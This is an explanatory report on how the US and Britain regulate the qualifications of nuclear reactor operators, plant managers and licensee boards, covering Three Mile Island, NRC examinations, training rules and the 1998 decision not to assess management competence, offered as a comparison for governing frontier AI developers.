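# Qualification requirements for nuclear plant managers and licensee boards, and what they offer AI developers

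## Who runs a nuclear plant and who answers for its safety

Qualification requirements for nuclear managers are the laws, licence conditions and industry practices that determine who may run a nuclear power plant and who may direct the company behind it. The people at the controls of a reactor face strict requirements, and in the United States each of them must pass a government examination. Requirements for plant managers, executives and directors vary by country. Some countries set a minimum number of years' experience, others make the company prove that its people are competent, and a few have the regulator approve a named manager. The question of who may hold such positions has recently arisen for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their managers also make decisions about risks to the public, but there are no comparable rules on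 who may do so.

### From the control room to the boardroom

An American plant has seven main posts in its chain of command. Titles vary between companies, and British stations often have a single station director in place of the plant manager and site vice-president. The right-hand column shows how an invented event, an emergency cooling pump failing a routine test, moves up the chain.

| Post | What the holder decides | When the pump fails |
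|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | How to work the controls, minute by minute, within written procedures; may shut the reactor down at once | Stops the test and reports the failure |
| Shift manager | Everything that happens at the plant during one shift, including whether to declare an emergency | Declares the pump out of service, which starts a time limit for repair or shutdown |
| Plant manager | The order of operating and maintenance work over weeks and months | Puts the repair ahead of other jobs, or prepares to shut down |
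| Site vice-president | The site's staffing, spending and standards | Finds out whether poor maintenance lay behind the failure |
| Chief nuclear officer | Policy for all the company's nuclear plants | Has the other plants check the same type of pump |
| Chief executive | How much money nuclear work gets against the rest of the business | Pays for new pumps, or puts the expense off |
| Board of directors | Who is chief executive; whether to build, extend or close plants | Asks whether such failures are becoming common |

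Shift managers and the control room supervisors under them hold a senior operator licence, which allows them to direct the work of reactor operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants this licence to individuals after an examination. Personal licences are required only up to about that level, so a chief nuclear officer does not need one.

Large companies add more layers in between. At Constellation, the biggest US nuclear operator, the chief nuclear officer has overall responsibility for the safe and reliable operation of the plants, according to Constellation's *Restoration Quality Assurance Program* (2024). A chief operating officer oversees the fleet's daily operation, with regional managers below. The chief nuclear officer reports to a chief generation officer, so the person responsible for nuclear safety does not report directly to the head of the company. Companies also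 differ in who signs the policy. M. G. Korsnick signed another American operator's *Quality Assurance Topical Report* as acting president and chief executive, while the chief nuclear officer was responsible for carrying out the programme.

People often rise through these posts one at a time. David Rhoades, who became Constellation's chief nuclear officer in 2021, had been a plant manager, a site vice-president and chief operating officer of the fleet (American Nuclear Society, *Constellation appoints new nuclear chief*, 2025). Rhoades's successor, Chris Mudrick, started in 1987 as an operator at a plant in Pennsylvania. Directors, who have the most authority over the budget, usually come from finance, law or another industry. They may never have worked in a power station, so they can be the people who know least about the reactor.

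### The licence and prime responsibility

A nuclear licence is a legal permission, with conditions, to build or run a nuclear installation. British law forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor on a site without one. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that each licence goes to one named company for one defined site. The licence usually carries 36 standard conditions and lasts indefinitely. It cannot pass to another company, so a new operator has to apply for its own. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues either a construction permit and later an operating licence, or a combined licence that covers both. The company that holds the licence is the licensee, and its directors are the licensee board, as distinct from the board of a parent company or shareholder.

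The licensee has prime responsibility for safety. It must keep the plant safe at all times, and the regulator's approval of a design or procedure does not remove that duty. This is partly because the licensee employs the staff, controls the money and watches the plant day and night, whereas inspectors see only a sample of what goes on. A regulator that took operating decisions would also end up judging its own work. And because the licensee gains if it skimps on safety, the law is meant to make it bear the cost as well. British operators must compensate people for nuclear injury and damage within set limits, whether or not they were at fault, and must hold insurance or other funds to cover this.

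ONR has several ways of making sure that the responsibility is real. If another company owns the applicant, the applicant must show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with its own authority. It may use the parent's technical department, provided the applicant understands the work well enough to judge it. Before granting the licence, ONR may have the applicant run its management arrangements for a period as though the licence were already in force, which ONR calls shadow working. ONR does its own assessment and also asks the applicant to state formally that it has judged itself ready.

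Individuals can also be held responsible for safety. In Britain, a court can convict a director or manager whose consent, connivance or neglect led to a health and safety offence by the company, and can then bar that person from serving as a director. Accountability is ordinarily milder in the United States. After an inspection of the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, for example, NRC inspectors discussed the results with the site vice-president, and the agency addressed its formal letter, *James A. FitzPatrick Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), to Rhoades as chief nuclear officer. The agency was not judging Rhoades's fitness for the post by doing so.

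### The safety case

A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a plant or activity is safe enough. The licensee must own it and keep it current. It starts from a claim, such as that the reactor will stay cool if the site loses its outside electricity supply. The argument might be that the site has spare diesel generators, that any one of them can power the pumps, and that they stand far enough apart that a single fire cannot destroy them all. Test records, fault calculations, and studies of how high a flood could reach provide the evidence. If one piece of evidence goes out of date, the claim may no longer hold. The tsunami that flooded the generators at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was higher than the plant's defences allowed for.

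In Britain, "safe enough" legally means that the licensee has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, weighing the cost of each further improvement against the safety it would add. ONR checks the case in stages that match the life of the plant. The company needs a study of the site's suitability to get its licence, a pre-construction safety report before it pours the first safety-related concrete, and further reports before it brings fuel to the site and starts the reactor. At each of these hold points, work stops until ONR has found the case adequate. Reviews of the whole case typically follow every ten years. American licensees put much of the same material into a safety analysis report.

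The safety case is one reason why plant managers and board members need to be competent, not just control room operators. A manager who postpones generator maintenance, or a board that cuts the engineering staff, can weaken the safety case without operating any controls. Someone with authority has to understand the safety case well enough to notice when a decision weakens it.

### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

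Regulators can write prescriptive rules, which specify what a licensee must do, or goal-setting rules, which specify a result and let the licensee decide how to achieve it. US staffing regulations, for example, are prescriptive. They set the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, based on how many reactors are running. The British licence condition on organisational capability is goal-setting. It requires "adequate" financial and human resources without giving a number, so the licensee has to work out how many people it needs, record its reasoning, and defend the answer to ONR.

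Prescriptive rules are easy to check, since an inspector can count the operators in a room, and every company knows whether it complies. However, they suit a mature technology better than a changing one, and a company may stop thinking once it has met them. Goal-setting rules require the licensee to understand its own risks, and they work better for unfamiliar designs. They also need more skilled people at both the licensee and the regulator, because the regulator has to judge whether the case for calling something "adequate" is sound or just well written, and two inspectors may disagree.

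Both countries combine exact requirements with some flexibility. ONR describes most, but not all, of its licence conditions as goal-setting, and some British duties are as exact as any in America. For example, a licensee must report a change of 5% or more in its ownership within ten days of learning of it. The NRC judges applications against a Standard Review Plan that is not itself binding. NRC's *Management and Technical Support Organization* (2016), the part of the plan on corporate management, explains that a company may depart from the plan if it identifies the differences and shows that its alternative still meets the regulations. The two countries' approaches still differ, most sharply on people's qualifications.

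### Three Mile Island

Most of the later American requirements were a response to the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and automatic systems shut the reactor down within seconds. A relief valve in the cooling system had opened to let off pressure, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a panel light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators cut the flow back within minutes because they saw a high water reading and had been trained to avoid overfilling the system. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped and nobody died, but the historian J. Samuel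 Walker, in *Three Mile Island* (2004), ranks the accident as the most important event in fifty years of US nuclear regulation.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported in October 1979. The training programme of Metropolitan Edison, the licensee that ran the plant, met the NRC's regulations, and the company's candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing tests. But the Kemeny Commission called the standards themselves "shallow" and inadequate for preparing operators to respond to the accident, as Time's *Energy* reported.

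The commission also held that nuclear power calls for managers with special qualifications and attitudes, and that Metropolitan Edison's parent, General Public Utilities, had paid too little attention to this. Responsibility was spread among the parent, its subsidiaries and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which Metropolitan Edison relied on for part of its training. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the emergency water. The mistake did no harm because the reactor was at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none reached the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident.

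The commission also concluded that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It thought the regulations had grown so bulky that companies put their effort into complying with them and mistook compliance for safety, which is the usual objection to prescriptive rules.

NRC nonetheless responded first by prescribing more, at least for operators. The several bodies that had investigated the accident did not entirely agree in their recommendations, but all wanted better management oversight and technical competence, according to NRC's *Personnel Qualification and Training* (1980), a draft guide. NRC moved quickly on technical competence. It set the pass mark in the operator examinations at 80% overall and 70% in each category, and it expanded testing on simulators. It also required every shift to have a technical adviser with about 60 semester hours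 of basic engineering and science, who could help the crew work out what was happening in an accident.

Management oversight was harder to quantify. NRC staff drafted criteria for judging a company's management and kept revising them as they used them. The requirements that remain in the NRC's review plan are modest. The applicant must name the corporate officer responsible for nuclear activities and promise that this officer will have no other duties that might distract from nuclear safety. Reviewers separately assess the people who will run the plant on site, under the NRC's *Operating Organization*. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to evaluate one another.

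Any such arrangement can be described by which posts it covers, who judges whether the holders are competent, and what happens when someone falls short. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the rules for the control room covered operators and their supervisors. The NRC examined them, and a candidate who failed got no licence. For more senior posts, the NRC read about the company's organisation and its staff's qualifications in the licence application, but examined nobody. When the company fell short, the NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, the legal maximum according to Time, while cleaning up the reactor cost nearly a billion dollars.

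## US rules on the experience and training of operators and plant managers

The operator examinations that the NRC toughened after Three Mile Island are still the strictest part of the American system. Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 55) requires them. Requirements for positions above the control room are shorter and less binding, and federal regulations set no minimum experience or training for a licensee's executives and directors.

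### Who may enter a licence class

An operator's licence covers a specific plant, and candidates apply through the company that runs it, so they first need a job with that company. The entry requirements come from the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which is part of INPO, the nuclear power companies' own institute. The NRC summarises them for people considering the career.

| Route | Minimum education | Minimum experience |
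|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | High school diploma | 18 months at a nuclear plant or military reactor, or 27 months at another kind of power plant |
| Senior operator, from an operator's post | High school diploma | 12 months with an active licence at the same site or a near-identical plant; 18 months at other plants or on a military reactor |
| Senior operator, from another plant job | Degree in engineering or a related science | 18 months of responsible work at a plant of the same reactor type; 27 months at another type; 36 months with an unrelated degree |
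| Senior operator, from teaching | High school diploma and the full senior operator course | More than four years as a certified instructor |

An engineer or maintenance manager can earn a senior operator licence without having worked as an operator. Head-office staff can also qualify if they deal with the plant often enough to understand its operation. When it is unclear whether a degree contains enough mathematics and science, a selection board chaired by the site vice-president decides.

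The course usually takes 18 to 24 months and combines classroom teaching, work in the plant and practice on a simulator, which is normally a copy of the control room where the candidate will work. Copying the control room is harder for new designs. When Southern Nuclear was preparing to run two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, the control room design was unfinished, so the company asked the NRC to approve an interim simulator for the examinations, according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*.

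### The application and the examination

At the end of the course, an authorised representative of the licensee certifies that the candidate has completed the training and that the licensee needs another licensed operator. The licensee also asks the NRC to hold the examination. By then the candidate must have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant itself or an approved simulator. A physician examines the candidate, because an operator who collapsed at the controls could endanger the plant.

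The detailed rules for the examination are in the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021). Under Revision 12 (2021), a reactor operator candidate answers 75 multiple-choice questions and needs 80% to pass. A senior operator candidate answers the same 75 plus 25 at the senior level, and needs 80% overall and at least 70% on the senior questions. The NRC adopted the 80% pass mark in 1980.

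Questions for senior operators deal more with judgement. A reactor operator might have to know which pumps start when pressure falls, while a senior operator might have to work out how long the plant may keep running with one emergency generator out of service, and which procedure applies if a second one fails. Part 55 lists the subjects for each operator licence. The senior list includes the limits in the plant's licence, the reasons for them, and the procedures for changing the plant's design.

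Examiners choose the questions by sampling from a catalogue of the knowledge and abilities the job requires. Specialists, including people who have worked at operating reactors, rate each item's importance to safe operation. The examination therefore reflects the job, provided the analysis of the job is good. Three Mile Island showed that good scores offer little protection if the questions omit the situation that later occurs.

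The licensee may write the examination itself, subject to NRC approval, and may also run and mark the written paper. NRC examiners conduct the operating test, which has two parts. One is the walk-through, in which the candidate carries out separate tasks, such as starting a backup generator, against a written standard. A new candidate for either licence performs 15 tasks, and a reactor operator moving up to a senior licence performs ten. Candidates must perform at least 80% of their tasks satisfactorily. Some tasks take place out in the plant, where the candidate must find the equipment and explain how to operate it.

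In the other part, candidates work as a crew on the simulator. The examiners might make an instrument fail, then a pump, and then start a leak while a backup system is not working. They grade each member separately, so a weak candidate cannot pass by relying on a strong crew. Senior candidates must also show they can direct the crew and apply the plant's operating limits as the situation changes.

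Anyone who fails the written examination or the operating test may apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. A candidate who passed one part can ask to be excused from repeating it.

### Keeping a licence

A licence lasts six years, but it ends sooner if the holder leaves the company or the company decides the holder no longer needs it. To keep the licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who works fewer can return only after at least 40 supervised hours on shift.

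Operators continue to be trained and tested after they are licensed. Each requalification cycle lasts no more than two years and includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators also take an operating test every year. In *Certificates for License?* (brettj22, 2015), a thread on a forum for nuclear workers, one operator replied that the licence was both a blessing and a curse. The operator had taken three of the written examinations and was about to give the licence up.

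The system requires a good deal of work from the companies. The NRC estimated in a paperwork notice that 94 respondents spend 171,299 hours a year on the reports and records that Part 55 requires. This is about 1,800 hours each, or close to one full-time job, not counting the training itself.

### The standard for plant managers

Plant managers do not have to pass a comparable examination. The regulation that applies to them most directly, 10 CFR 50.34(b)(6)(i), requires a company applying to operate a plant to describe its organisation, the responsibilities and authority of its posts, and the qualifications its personnel must have. Another section requires the same of applicants for a combined licence. Neither section sets minimum qualifications, so the company proposes them and the NRC reviews them.

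Most companies take their minimum experience and training requirements from an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.1. A committee of the American Nuclear Society (ANS), the main US professional body in the field, writes the standard, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves it. The NRC endorses it in Regulatory Guide 1.8, *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (current version Revision 4, 2019). Like the Standard Review Plan, the guide is not binding in itself, but a company must comply once its plant's technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence) refer to the guide or the standard.

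The edition matters because a plant may keep following the one that the NRC accepted for it. The original 1971 standard, ANSI N18.1, required a plant manager to have ten years of responsible power plant experience, at least three of them nuclear. Up to four years of relevant academic study could count towards the other seven. The manager did not need a degree. NRC's *Clarification of Regulatory Guide 1.8 on Qualification of Radiation Protection Manager* summarises a 1977 letter in which the NRC confirmed this to the utility Duke Power. At that time, reactor engineer was the only post at the station that required a degree. The NRC thought that people learned to manage radiation protection almost entirely on the job.

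The Three Mile Island accident changed the minimum requirements for control room staff much sooner than those for plant managers. ANS revised its standard in 1981 in response to the accident. When the NRC updated its guide in 1987, it endorsed the new criteria for shift supervisors, operators, shift technical advisers and radiation protection staff, but kept the 1971 edition for every other post. The guide kept the pre-accident criteria for plant managers until Revision 3 in 2000.

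The 1993 edition, which Revision 3 endorsed, also required a plant manager to know how the plant operates. According to a contributor who quoted the clause in the thread that brettj22 started, there were four ways to meet this requirement:

- holding a senior operator licence;
- having held one in the past;
- having a certificate of equivalent knowledge;
- having operational knowledge "consistent with the requirements" of the plant manager's job.

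The last option gives the company wide discretion, because it specifies no test and no outside judge. Some companies require more. The same contributor's station expected every manager except the head of business and finance to have at least a senior operator certificate. The company issues these certificates, which do not lead to an NRC licence. The course is shorter than a licence class, at about six months according to another contributor.

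Revision 4 endorses the 2014 edition of the standard. It cites that edition's clauses by number but does not reprint the minimum experience requirements, and ANS sells the standard separately.

An inspector can easily check whether someone has the minimum years of experience, but years are a rough measure of competence, because ten years at a badly run plant count for as much as ten years at a good one. The minimum does at least prevent a company from giving the job to someone who has never worked in a power station.

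### Licensed managers and temporary appointments

Revision 4 adds two firm requirements for posts between the control room and the top of the plant. At all times, either the operations manager or the senior manager responsible for operations must hold a senior operator licence. This means that someone in the management line has passed the NRC's examination and can judge from their own knowledge whether an instruction from above would put the crew in difficulty. The plant manager may be that person but does not have to be. The rule is stricter for shift managers, whose licence must be active while they directly supervise operations.

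The guide also allows a middle manager who lacks the qualifications for a post to fill it, but only for up to one year and only with a qualified assistant who reports directly to the manager and helps with decisions. A company may not get around the one-year limit by appointing one unqualified person after another.

The NRC wrote this limit because its inspectors had found that some plants had appointed unqualified radiation protection managers, and others had made temporary appointments that lasted so long they looked permanent. Even when a minimum is written down, somebody needs to check whether companies are following it. A radiation protection manager has to be able to insist that workers stop a job or do it differently, and someone who does not know the plant's hazards may not know when to do so. The NRC also discovered that it had accidentally deleted some of its guidance on the post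 from the previous revision.

### Training for nine kinds of job

Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.120, covers training. The NRC issued it in 1993, after a court had ruled in 1990 that a policy statement was not enough to satisfy Congress. It requires companies to use a systems approach to training, which means deriving the training from an analysis of the job. NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993) sets out five elements. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island shows how they could work in practice:

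1. **Analyse the job.** Specialists list what the crew must be able to do, including recognising that a relief valve has stuck open.
2. **Set learning objectives.** One might be to identify the leak from temperature and pressure readings, even though the panel light suggests that the valve is shut.
3. **Design the training and carry it out.** Instructors explain what the light actually measures, then run the fault on a simulator.
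4. **Test the trainees.** Each one has to find the leak and stop it without help.
5. **Evaluate the programme and revise it.** If crews still make the mistake at work, or another plant reports a similar event, the company changes the course.

A company that used all five properly would have had a reason to change its training after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. The method's weakness is that it depends on someone thinking of the task. If nobody includes an event in the analysis, it will not appear in the objectives or the tests.

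The regulation applies to nine categories of people, according to FindLaw's copy of the text: non-licensed operators, shift supervisors, shift technical advisers, instrument and control technicians, electrical maintenance personnel, mechanical maintenance personnel, radiological protection technicians, chemistry technicians, and engineering support personnel. Control room operators are not on the list because Part 55 already covers them. Plant managers, site vice-presidents, chief nuclear officers, chief executives and directors are not on it either. The company's management must periodically review whether the training is effective, but the regulation does not require those managers to have any training themselves.

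The NRC's earlier policy had a category called "on-site technical staff and managers". Companies commenting on the draft regulation asked the NRC to rename it "engineering support personnel" so that the rule would match the industry's accreditation programme, which did not include managers. The NRC agreed. It stated that the new name did not change who the rule covered, and that shift supervisor was the only supervisory post in the rule.

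Several commenters also doubted whether job analysis suited every post. They accepted that it worked for some staff, but wanted companies to be free to use other ways of deciding what shift supervisors, technical advisers, technical staff and managers needed to learn. Their concern is reasonable, because an instructor can observe the steps in a technician's work on a pump, while a plant manager may have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to delay a restart. The NRC replied that the companies' existing analyses were good enough and that it did not want anyone to follow the method rigidly. Companies could add whatever they thought necessary.

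The NRC also explained that "qualification" in this regulation means being able to do the tasks of the job. It does not replace other requirements, such as the minimum education an employer sets. The licensee must also make sure that contractors who work independently in any of the nine categories are qualified.

### Checking a candidate for plant manager

Suppose a company wants to promote its maintenance manager to plant manager. The candidate has a degree in mechanical engineering, spent five years supervising maintenance at a gas-fired power station and has since worked at the nuclear plant for eleven years, but has never held an operator's licence. A plant normally follows one edition of the standard, but the table includes two to show how they differ.

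| Requirement | Result for this candidate |
|---|---|
| Part 55: a licence for people who work the controls or direct operators | The post needs no licence, but the candidate may not direct the operators' licensed work |
| 1971 standard: ten years' responsible experience, including three nuclear | Meets it, with sixteen years, eleven of them nuclear |
| 1993 standard: operational knowledge, shown in one of four ways | Meets it if the company judges the candidate's knowledge sufficient, or after a certificate course |
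| Regulatory Guide 1.8: a senior operator licence for the operations manager or the senior manager over operations | The plant complies as long as the operations manager has a licence |
| Regulatory Guide 1.8: a one-year limit on unqualified middle managers | Applies to the person who takes over the maintenance post, not to the plant manager |
| 10 CFR 50.120: training for nine categories of personnel | The plant manager is not in any of them |
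| 10 CFR 50.34(b)(6)(i): qualification requirements in the application | The company has already described what the post requires, and the NRC does not approve the individual |

The company can appoint a plant manager without an examination, an NRC interview or a required course. The listed requirements don't test whether the candidate can balance the maintenance budget against safety, respond to bad news from the control room, or refuse a demand from head office to restart the reactor. The company may well assess these abilities, but it does so on its own initiative.

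The arrangement also depends on other people staying in their jobs. If the operations manager resigned and an unlicensed deputy took over, the plant would no longer have a licence holder in either of the two posts. The one-year allowance for temporary managers would not help, because the licence requirement applies at all times. The new plant manager, who has an engineering degree and far more than 18 months' experience, could enter a senior operator class straight away, but the course would take up to two years. The company would have to move a licensed person into the operations post first.

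### Part 53 and new reactors

These rules are not fully suited to new kinds of reactor. The NRC explained that they were developed mainly around water-cooled reactors when it proposed a separate set of regulations, 10 CFR Part 53. The new set became final on 30 March 2026. Developers of any type of commercial reactor can choose it, and existing plants can stay under the older regulations.

Part 53 keeps the systems approach to training but prescribes less about who receives it. eCFR's *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel* replaces the nine categories with three: supervisors, technicians and other appropriate operating personnel. This wording is close to that of the 1982 Act of Congress that led to 10 CFR 50.120. The section's only example of supervisors is shift supervisors, and it does not mention executives or directors. The timing is also looser, because a Part 53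 licensee has to start training early enough to have trained people ready, while an applicant under the older rule must have its training programme in place 18 months before loading fuel.

The NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53 contained a larger change for operators. At plants that could get through an accident safely without anyone having to act, operators would have worked under a general licence instead of individual ones. The company would have trained and tested them under a programme approved by the NRC, and those who completed it would have been licensed automatically, with no individual application or government examination. Operators at other plants would still have needed individual licences.

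The argument for a general licence is that examining operators matters less when they have less to do. If gravity and natural circulation keep the fuel cool, a control room mistake may cost the company money without endangering anyone. The objection is that this argument relies heavily on the safety case. If the designers have overlooked a way for the cooling to fail, the plant may need skilled operators, and the NRC will already have stopped examining them individually. Less scrutiny of operators would also make the engineers and managers who maintain the safety case more important, but the training rule in Part 53 does not cover senior managers.

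### The 2026 proposals

The NRC is now rewriting many of its other regulations. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise its rules and license reactors faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the programme that followed. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, the committee supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the agency had assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety.

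The NRC released its broadest proposal on 1 July 2026. The 553-page document would let companies renew operating licences for 40 years at a time, start some construction earlier and use a simpler quality assurance system. It would amend eight parts of the regulations, but not Part 55, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. None of the 17 main provisions summarised in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) concerns the qualifications of operators or managers.

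In May, the NRC published a separate proposed rule for microreactors, which are small enough to supply a military base or a data centre. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) reported that the NRC could license such a plant within six months to a year of accepting the application. A conventional operators' course takes longer than that, so a company using such a course would have to begin training before it applied for the plant's licence.

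Only the proposal announced in September is known to deal directly with the control room. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), one of the ten changes in the NRC's summary would add flexibility in licensing control room staff. An earlier draft amendment to Part 55 gives some idea of what flexibility can mean. As the NRC described it, that draft would have allowed alternatives to the plant walk-through while a reactor was still under construction, and would have let the agency waive some examination requirements at sites with several reactors of the same design.

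None of these three proposals was final by early December 2026. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives January 2027 for the final microreactor rule, February for the final version of the July proposal, and the end of March for that of the September proposal. These dates may change. In August, American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December for the final version of the July proposal.

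In October, the NRC finished one major reactor rule under the order. The rule lets developers support their applications with test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still show that their own design and site meet the NRC's requirements. The rule does not change who may operate a reactor or manage a plant.

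## Why the US regulator does not assess management competence

Under American rules, the company judges whether its plant manager is competent. The NRC could still form its own view during inspections, and in 1998 its staff offered the Commission several ways to do so, but the Commission rejected most of them. NRC inspectors may infer from the state of a plant how well its managers run it, but they do not assess the managers themselves.

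### The Three Mile Island Unit 1 restart case

The NRC had once taken a very different approach. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was closed for refuelling when the accident happened at Unit 2, and the NRC ordered Metropolitan Edison to keep Unit 1 closed until a hearing board had considered whether the company could run it safely. In March 1980 the Commission told the board to look at management as well as equipment. The board had to decide, among other things, whether the chain of command at the plant and at head office suited safe operation, and whether the finance department could improperly influence technical decisions. Residents and campaign groups joined the case and cross-examined the company's witnesses.

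The board found in the company's favour on management in August 1981. But by then the NRC had learned that two senior operators had cheated in their licensing examinations that April, and the board reopened the hearing. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests that staff had falsified at Unit 2 before the accident. An appeal board wanted further hearings, but the Commission decided it did not need all of them, and in May 1985 it voted four to one to let Unit 1 restart. The parent company had meanwhile moved its reactors into a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear, with new leadership. Unit 1 started up in October 1985, six and a half years after the accident.

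So the NRC can examine a company's management in public, at both plant and corporate level, and keep a reactor shut while it does so. But the process took years, and the board made its first favourable finding before it heard the worst evidence. That evidence came from examination papers and a former operator, and questioning executives about their qualifications would probably not have revealed it.

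### The 1997 criticism

The NRC's inspection guidance once included an assessment of management, but the agency dropped it in the early 1990s while streamlining inspections. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) that the NRC had no effective process for ensuring that licensees kept competent managers in their plants.

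GAO studied three plants with long histories of uncorrected problems: Salem in New Jersey, Millstone in Connecticut and Cooper in Nebraska. Staff at Cooper passed a test of the control room's air pressure by manipulating the pressure in adjoining buildings. At Millstone in 1993, workers tried about 30 times over 74 days to repair a leaking valve so they could avoid shutting down the reactor. NRC inspectors knew about the attempts. The senior inspector on site recommended a shutdown, but the NRC's regional managers saw no regulatory basis for one and left the matter to the company.

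An independent auditor traced Millstone's condition to decisions its managers made in the late 1980s. The managers expected competition and wanted to cut costs, so they put off maintenance and ran the plant close to the regulatory minimum. The eventual repairs cost several hundred million dollars. The NRC often blamed management in cases like this, but usually only afterwards, and its routine inspection reports avoided mentioning managers' competence.

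GAO recommended that the NRC require its inspections to assess management competence and performance. Officials from the NRC and the industry had told GAO that competence was the licensee's responsibility and that the NRC lacked the skills to judge it. GAO accepted that the NRC would need trained people and objective criteria. Arthur Andersen, a consulting firm the NRC had hired to review its procedures, had already advised it to recruit experts or train its own staff to make these assessments.

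### The five options in SECY-98-059

The NRC's staff responded in March 1998 with a policy paper, SECY-98-059. *Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management* (Callan, 1998) gave the Commission five options. L. Joseph Callan was the agency's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official.

The paper distinguishes management performance from management competence, which GAO had treated as one thing. Management performance is how well an organisation's practices produce safe operation, and the evidence for it includes the organisation's culture, communications and ability to learn. Management competence is the managers' own knowledge, skills and attributes. Suppose technicians have stopped reporting small faults because nobody repairs them. Someone assessing performance would look for this lack of reporting, whoever was in charge, while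 someone assessing competence would ask whether the plant manager understood why it was dangerous and knew how to get technicians reporting again.

| Option | What the NRC would do | Cost of rules, guidance and training | Chance of success | Value as early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect plants but draw no conclusions about management | Minimal | High | Not applicable |
| 2 | Infer management performance from ordinary inspections, with better guidance | 1 staff-year and $0.5 million | High | Low |
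| 3 | Carry out targeted inspections for signs of poor management performance | 11 staff-years and $0.7 million | High | Medium |
| 4 | Set standards for management performance and enforce them | 14 staff-years and $2 million | Medium | High |
| 5 | Set standards for management competence and enforce them | 16 staff-years and $2.5 million | Low | Unknown |

The staff assigned the ratings, and each cost is the sum of the separate items in their estimates. The costs exclude the inspectors' time that the NRC would have had to move from equipment to management, which the staff rated as medium for option 3 and high for options 4 and 5.

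The staff did not try to answer the questions that option 5 raised. The NRC would have had to decide which posts to cover, whether to judge individuals or whole teams, and whether managers needed formal qualifications. It could have inspected managers itself, required companies to do so, or brought in a third party. It could also have licensed individual managers, as it does operators. Callan expected the work to need a special corps of inspectors and outside specialists. The agency's lawyers did not object to the paper but warned of significant legal issues if the Commission chose option 4 or 5, both of which needed new regulations.

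Cost alone is a weak reason for rejecting the more ambitious options. By GAO's figures, an idle plant cost its owner $2.5 million in eight to ten days. The "unknown" in the last row was a more serious problem, because the staff could not tell the Commission whether assessing managers' competence would give any warning of trouble. They expected option 4, which assessed the organisation, to give the best warning.

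### The vote and the June 1998 order

The four commissioners then in office voted in May, and none chose option 3, 4 or 5, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998). Greta Dicus and Edward McGaffigan approved option 2 only as far as it described what the staff already did. The chairman, Shirley Jackson, approved all of option 2, including the better guidance, and also wanted a report on whether anyone could measure management performance directly and on the state of the art in assessing competence. Nils Diaz preferred option 1 and would have stopped all work on assessing management as an early warning.

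All four then agreed on an order, which John Hoyle, the Commission's secretary, sent to Callan on 29 June (Hoyle 1998, *Staff Requirements*). The order allowed the staff to go on inferring management performance from inspections, routine assessments and the follow-up of events, but it ended that year's spending on a systematic method for making these inferences and ruled out such spending for the next two years. It also barred the staff from using management performance or competence as an input when developing leading indicators, the measures meant to show decline before it becomes serious.

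GAO later closed the competence recommendation from *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) as not implemented. The NRC's stated reason was that such an assessment would not be a "comprehensive and direct assessment of licensee management performance". The same phrase appears in SECY-98-059, but there it describes the weakness of relying on existing inspection data, a method that the NRC staff considered incomplete but the Commission kept. After studying inspection records from eight sites, the staff had also concluded that such data would probably not give early warning.

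The NRC was similarly cautious about assessing whether employees felt free to raise safety concerns. In July, Callan (1998), in *Proposed Options for Assessing a Licensee's Safety Conscious Work Environment*, offered options that included regular NRC surveys of plant staff, which would have taken about eight staff-months a year. The surveys might have revealed, before anyone complained, that workers were becoming afraid to speak up. Callan recommended continuing to deal with problems case by case, with better guidance, and admitted that NRC staff had not consistently followed the existing guidance. The NRC (1998) voting summary shows that Jackson and McGaffigan agreed with him, while Diaz wanted the NRC to stop assessing the matter independently.

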